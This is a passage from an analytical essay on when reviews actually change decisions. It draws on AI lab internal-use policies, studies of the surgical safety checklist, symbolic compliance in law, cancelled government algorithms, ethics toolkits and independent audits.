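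The sources were anonymous, and people who are alarmed have more reason to talk to a reporter than people who aren't. Their accounts also don't establish whether the reviews worked. The models were still unreleased, which could mean the reviews were holding them back. But the companies may not have finished preparing them for sale, and the employees feared what executives would do next.

Some people at the labs want to keep future models for internal use only. Anthropic's spokesperson objected that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and the Hugging Face break-in, which Mills attributes to unreleased models, supports the point. A rule that applies only at release would not have covered those models. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development only for Critical abilities. Anthropic reviews models before using them internally, although Calvin complains that the compliance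 framework Anthropic wrote to supplement its main policy has no binding provisions on internal use.

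## Under what conditions does a review affect the decision?

The same procedure can change practice in one place and make little difference in another. The best-measured example is a surgical safety checklist. Deaths fell by nearly half after eight hospitals introduced a 19-item version, but when hospitals across Ontario adopted similar checklists, deaths fell so little that the change could have been due to chance. Research on ethics tools and cancelled algorithms suggests that a review has the most effect when somebody can expose the project or withhold something it needs, and then checks what its owners do. Starting early and using independent reviewers probably help, but owners can easily ignore independent advice if nobody can put this kind of pressure on them.

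### One checklist, two results

Like an ethics deliberation tool, the World Health Organization's surgical checklist makes busy people stop and answer set questions. The surgical team goes through it aloud before the anaesthetic, the first cut and the patient's departure from the room. They confirm the patient's identity and the planned operation, for example, and count the sponges and needles. Unlike most ethics reviews, the checklist has an outcome that researchers can count.

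*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) compared patients before and after a checklist was introduced at eight hospitals in cities from Seattle to Ifakara, Tanzania. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) made the same comparison at 101 hospitals, which had adopted checklists because the province planned to publish each hospital's compliance.

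| | Eight hospitals | Ontario |
|---|---|---|
| Sample before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 patients | 109,341 and 106,370 procedures |
| Deaths | 1.5%, then 0.8% | 0.71%, then 0.65% (not significant) |
| Complications | 11.0%, then 7.0% | 3.86%, then 3.82% (not significant) |
| Support for staff | Local leader and training at every site | No formal team training required |
| Evidence of use | Six safety steps all done for 34.2% of patients, then 56.7% | Hospitals reported at least 98% compliance after June 2010 |

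Supporters of the checklist blame the way Ontario introduced it. Each of the eight hospitals had a local project leader, the backing of its managers and a visit from the lead researchers. In The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*, the patient safety researcher Lucian Leape doubts the high compliance that Ontario's hospitals reported. If staff ticked the boxes without having the conversations, the Ontario results don't show how well the checklist works when used as intended. But 97 of the 101 Ontario hospitals ran an educational programme or made some other special effort, so lack of training can't be the whole explanation.

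Sceptics think the first study exaggerated the benefit. Neither study had a comparison group, and staff at the eight hospitals knew researchers were studying them, which may have made them more careful. Differences between the patients don't explain much of the difference in results. About 60% of Ontario's patients had surgery without being admitted, and few of those were likely to die, but even among admitted patients deaths fell only from 1.71% to 1.58%. The Ontario results are compatible with a reduction of about a fifth in the odds of death, but not with a halving.

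*Is WHO's surgical safety checklist being hyped?* (Urbach, Dimick and colleagues, 2019) is a debate between the lead researchers on both sides. Haynes and the surgeon Atul Gawande objected that Ontario had measured the results too soon. This objection is weak because Ontario's measurements began three months after each hospital introduced its checklist, while those in the eight hospitals began in the first week. Their better evidence came from Scotland, where surgical deaths fell by 39% during a national programme that made the checklist compulsory and supported staff in using it. Deaths among patients who had no operation did not fall in the same way.

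In South Carolina, deaths fell by 22% in hospitals that completed a voluntary training programme, but not across the state as a whole. Urbach and Dimick replied that hospitals able to finish such a programme differ from the rest in many ways. Haynes and Gawande accepted that capable teams are the most likely to use a checklist well, but said even these teams need a tool. Both sides want hospitals to keep the checklist, and Urbach and Dimick think its real benefits are in teamwork and staff satisfaction.

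Scotland's result suggests that a compulsory checklist can still be useful if staff get help with it. A technology company that requires every team to complete an ethics form and then counts the forms is more like Ontario.

### How paperwork becomes proof

Ontario's near-perfect compliance figures may be an example of symbolic compliance. The sociologist Lauren Edelman developed the best-known account of how it arises, based on American employment law. The law bans discrimination but is vague about what employers must do to prevent it, so they create their own harassment policies, grievance procedures and formal staff evaluations. In *When organizations rule*, Edelman, Krieger and colleagues describe how people inside the organisation, and later judges, come to treat these structures as signs of compliance. They call this process legal endogeneity, because the organisations bound by a law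 help to decide what counts as obeying it.

Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015), in *When "Best Practices" Win, Employees Lose*, looked for the effect in a representative sample of federal court opinions from the first 35 years after the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Employers were much more likely to win when judges relied on the existence of such structures without examining them. This is a correlation, and some of those employers may have discriminated less. But a judge can't tell whether a grievance procedure works without examining it.

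*Privacy Law's False Promise* (Waldman, 2020) applies the theory to data protection. Drawing on interviews with engineers, privacy staff and executives at companies that sell compliance products, the law professor Ari Waldman argues that people mistake "toothless trainings, audits, and paper trails" for obedience to the law. Axios' *The privacy smokescreen* (2019) reports that he counts impact assessments among these substitutes. He told the privacy scholar Daniel Solove in an interview that technology companies are good at turning the GDPR's procedural duties into box-ticking.

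The city with face-matching cameras could go through the same steps without anyone acting in bad faith. The law requires it to assess the risks to people's rights. Its lawyers turn that duty into a template, an officer fills it in, and a manager signs it. A regulator who asks whether the city assessed the risks then receives a signed document and closes the file, even though no one has asked why the watchlist has no limits.

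The last step is the easiest for an outsider to interrupt. The Court of Appeal and the Dutch government's consultants both compared a document with something outside it. The court found a mistaken assumption in South Wales Police's assessment, and the consultants checked what Microsoft's software was actually sending.

Waldman's interviews are good evidence of how privacy staff and vendors think about compliance, but they can't show how often an assessment leaves a product unchanged. Edelman's theory has a similar gap. *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019), an essay on Edelman's book, asks when symbolic structures might be effective. These structures may sometimes be useful by accident, since a grievance procedure adopted for show still gives employees somewhere to complain, and an organization can lose a court case because its impact assessment was poor.

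### What stopped 61 government systems

Another way to find out what matters is to look at why governments dropped systems. *Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) identified 61 automated systems that public bodies in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused or cancelled, including some they banned before use. The researchers recorded every factor that seemed to influence each decision, so a system can appear in several rows of this table.

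| Factor | Systems | Share of 61 |
|---|---|---|
| Government doubts about whether the system worked | 31 | 51% |
| Criticism or protest from civil society | 26 | 43% |
| Critical media investigation | 24 | 39% |
| Legal action | 19 | 31% |
| Government concern about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 | 21% |
| Critical review by a government body | 12 | 20% |
| Political intervention | 8 | 13% |

Poor performance was therefore the most common factor, ahead of press criticism. Lawsuits were less common than the table suggests, because nine of the 19 legal actions were bans passed by city councils. Redden and colleagues did not count impact assessments separately, though some may have contributed to the government's own doubts. They also finished collecting cases in September 2020, only months after Canada's requirement took effect, so many of these systems had probably never had an algorithmic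 assessment.

The sources make publicity look more important than it is. The team asked experts for examples and searched news reports, government documents and websites. These methods would miss a system that an agency quietly dropped after an internal review. The researchers also judged for themselves what mattered, and their judgements may differ from the reasons officials gave.

*The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) examines 40 public campaigns against algorithms used by companies, charities and governments. By the time of the study, the owners had abandoned 24 of the algorithms, mostly by choice and after putting them into use. Relatively few owners explained why. Their statements often mentioned harm, but the paper does not count the reasons. The team chose well-documented cases, so 24 out of 40 is not a success rate for campaigns in general.

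The histories are more useful for comparing how quickly different kinds of pressure worked. In May 2023, an activist posted screenshots of harmful dieting advice from Tessa, a chatbot run by the US National Eating Disorders Association. The post spread widely, and two days later the association announced that it would shut Tessa down. Oregon's human services department had been piloting a tool to predict child abuse and neglect for four years when the Associated Press published a critical story about such tools. Within two weeks, the department decided to stop using its tool.

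Courts took much longer, often several years. Lawyers for disabled people in Idaho spent 2,000 hours and more than $40,000 on experts before they won a settlement over an algorithm that had cut home care budgets. But a court can stop an owner who does not care about bad publicity. In June 2023, Human Rights Watch published a critical investigation of Jordan's system for allocating cash to poor families, and large news outlets covered it. The government was still using the system when Johnson and colleagues wrote, although earlier complaints had led officials to stop using it to set the amount each family received.

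Regulators can also enforce the law without a long trial. Clearview AI, which sells face recognition to police, told Canadian privacy regulators during their joint investigation that it would stop offering the service in Canada. Media reports had prompted the investigation, so it is hard to separate the effect of publicity from that of enforcement. Redden and colleagues found critical media coverage in almost every case where a government body had published a critical review.

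### Early timing and projects already under way

Of the 61 government systems, officials cancelled three during development, nine after a pilot and 31 after putting them into use. The other 18 cases were bans or moratoria, mostly on face recognition. Ideas dropped at the planning stage rarely make the news, so these figures do not show that late reviews work better. Cancelling a system already in use tends to require critical press coverage, a government review or a legal challenge. Of the 31 such systems, 17 had attracted investigative or critical coverage, and 18 ended as a result of a government review or a legal challenge.

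Part of the reason is arithmetic. Suppose the city's cameras cost $1 million, their expected benefit is worth $1.1 million, and an assessor could somehow price the harm to residents at $300,000. Before the city signs the contract, the project has a net value of −$200,000, so the city should not buy the cameras. Once the city has spent $900,000 that it can't recover, only $100,000 of the cost remains. Finishing the project is then worth $700,000, so the same assessment supports going ahead.

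Commitment bias adds to this. People who have chosen a project tend to judge it more favorably than newcomers would, and may put more money into it after bad news, partly to avoid admitting a mistake. If the harm turned out to be $1.2 million, the city should stop even after spending the $900,000, because finishing would leave it $200,000 worse off than stopping would. A manager who had promised the mayor a working system might still call the risk "medium", or argue that stopping would waste the $900,000, even though the city can't recover that money by finishing.

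Australia's automated debt system, known as robodebt, fits this pattern. It wrongly accused thousands of people of being overpaid benefits and left them to prove otherwise. Redden and colleagues report that it ran for nearly four years despite government reviews, media coverage and legal challenges. Ministers may have wanted the money it brought in, so its persistence doesn't prove bias. But it shows that repeated critical reviews can fail to stop a system whose owners want to keep it.

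Other people also come to depend on a running system. Johnson and colleagues found that stand-alone products such as chatbots were much easier to abandon than algorithms built into an agency's work. When a court struck down the algorithm that Arkansas used to allocate home care, officials had to train human assessors quickly. Johnson and colleagues recommend budgeting for a replacement from the start, which would also make it easier for later reviewers to recommend stopping the system.

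The best evidence for starting a review early comes from owners who announced their plans before using a system. Missouri did this with an algorithm for allocating home care, and a group of legal aid organisations, researchers and nurses then estimated how it would affect 1,200 patients. Johnson and colleagues report that owners who gave early notice sometimes dropped the system before it could harm anyone. Pittsburgh, by contrast, began a predictive policing pilot in February 2017, and residents learned of it only through a research paper in October 2018. But early notice brings publicity as well as time for review, and these cases can't show which of the two led owners to drop a system.

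### Power to withhold something

Johnson and colleagues found that owners abandoned algorithms in consumer products more quickly than those that organisations used to make decisions about people. Someone who dislikes a chatbot can stop using it and tell others, whereas a person applying for benefits has no other welfare office to go to. Consumers are also more likely to know that an algorithm is involved, which may explain part of the difference.

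Formal reviewers affect decisions more when they have similar power over the project. Stanford's funder could withhold a grant, and the Dutch buyers could advise a whole public sector against a product. But conference reviewers lost their influence once authors submitted their papers elsewhere.

Staff who work on ethics inside a company can usually withhold much less. One data ethics specialist interviewed by Worth and colleagues in 2025 said that the work has to be part of a larger function, such as data governance, or it "will end up being de-prioritised or de-funded". Another interviewee had found that public bodies and non-profits were more engaged, but that private companies that did engage were more likely to build the questions into their rules. That is one person's impression, but it suggests that an organisation can be enthusiastic about the questions without giving them authority.

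Pay and promotion can also reduce a review's effect on the decision. If a company rewards good documentation but raising concerns can harm a career, an analyst has reason to finish the assessment before the launch date rather than recommend a delay. Practitioners have reported both pressures, but neither the review by Deng and colleagues nor the 2020 checklist study measured how often these pressures changed a launch decision.

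### Do toolkits narrow the question?

Giving staff more authority won't help if the tool keeps them from asking the most important question, which is whether the project should happen at all. Hollanek's *The ethico-politics of design toolkits* (2024) argues that most AI ethics toolkits reduce ethics to boxes for engineers to tick, and that this limits how much the toolkits can change. Part of the problem is that they separate ethical questions from political ones. Citing the same paper, Worth and colleagues say the tools often omit the question of whether a project should happen, and tend to leave out labour rights and the environment.

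*Seeing Like a Toolkit* (2022) makes a related argument about the tools' intended users. According to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, toolkits for engineers often present ethics as writing and meeting specifications, while those for executives present it as a business risk and a way to stand out from competitors. In the camera project, the engineers would compare error rates between groups and the executives would assess the risk of a scandal. Both could do this well without discussing whether the police should scan crowds.

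The main answer from users of the Data Ethics Canvas is that a published tool gives staff the standing to raise a concern. One user added that a non-profit's name on the tool reassured people, particularly at small companies and start-ups. Even quite basic questions can have this effect.

The interviews support both sides. As Hollanek would predict, one user complained that the Canvas had nothing on the environment, a major concern with AI models. Most workshops included only people from the organisation running the project, so anyone likely to be harmed by it had no chance to add what was missing. But the Canvas's openness let experienced users rewrite questions and bring in their own cases. Hollanek would also keep toolkits, and recommends using several without overselling what they can do. Some newer ones, which draw on feminist theory and critical design, are meant to bring the political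 questions back.

### Independence from the project's owner

An independent reviewer has less reason to protect the project. Baden-Württemberg, a German state, invited an outside review of PRECOBS, a predictive policing system which it was trialling. Redden and colleagues report that the findings informed the state's decision not to adopt the system, and they recommend the review as an example of good practice. Besides being independent, the review had the advantage that the state had asked for it, and had done so during a trial, when it could still reject the system fairly easily.

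Independent testing can also lead to a redesign. Several hundred US hospitals used a model from Epic, a maker of hospital software, to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. After outside researchers exposed the model's flaws, Epic changed the data it used and what it predicted, and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data. The researchers had no formal power over Epic, but its customers could read their results.

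Outsiders need access to a system to review it. Researchers can send test questions to a public chatbot, but not to a tool that only social workers can open. Jordan's government would not release the poverty indicators its cash assistance system used, so critics had to interview the affected families instead.

Making a reviewer independent does not make organizations listen to it. Axon announced its Taser drone after its outside board had voted against a smaller pilot, and robodebt continued for years despite external scrutiny. The Department of Homeland Security's internal privacy office may have achieved more because its head reported directly to the secretary and could go to Congress. Outside reviewers seem most useful for finding problems in a system, but getting its owner to act on them takes some other form of pressure.

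### Follow-up

A promise made during a review changes the project only if people keep it. Urbach and colleagues describe a Dutch hospital where staff fully completed the surgical checklist for only 39% of operations after it became compulsory. The odds of death fell sharply among patients whose checklists were complete and did not fall among the rest. Much of that gap probably reflects which patients got a full checklist, since teams have less time for forms in an emergency. Even so, the 39% figure shows that a rule is not good evidence of what staff do. Haynes and Gawande report a similar pattern in England's health service, where staff documented the checklist at very high rates but used it inconsistently.

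Checking may also change behaviour directly. Every hospital in the eight-hospital study had a full-time data collector. If staff were more careful because someone was keeping records, the study is a weaker test of the checklist, but it also gives hospitals a reason to keep records when they introduce one. The results held up when the researchers allowed for the presence of an observer in the operating room, so the effect did not depend on having one there.

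Cancelled systems need follow-up too. Johnson and colleagues found that in most of the cases where an owner abandoned an algorithm after using it, nobody went back to correct its past decisions. Britain's exam boards were an exception. After protests in 2020, they withdrew the grades an algorithm had assigned and used teachers' assessments instead.

The technology itself can also reappear. Los Angeles police stopped using PredPol, a predictive policing product, in 2020. The company changed its name to Geolitica in 2021. Records requests revealed that dozens of American cities had held contracts with the company, many of them previously undisclosed. In 2023 SoundThinking, which makes a gunshot detection system for police, acquired some of Geolitica's intellectual property. SoundThinking still maintained versions of the prediction software when Johnson and colleagues published their study.
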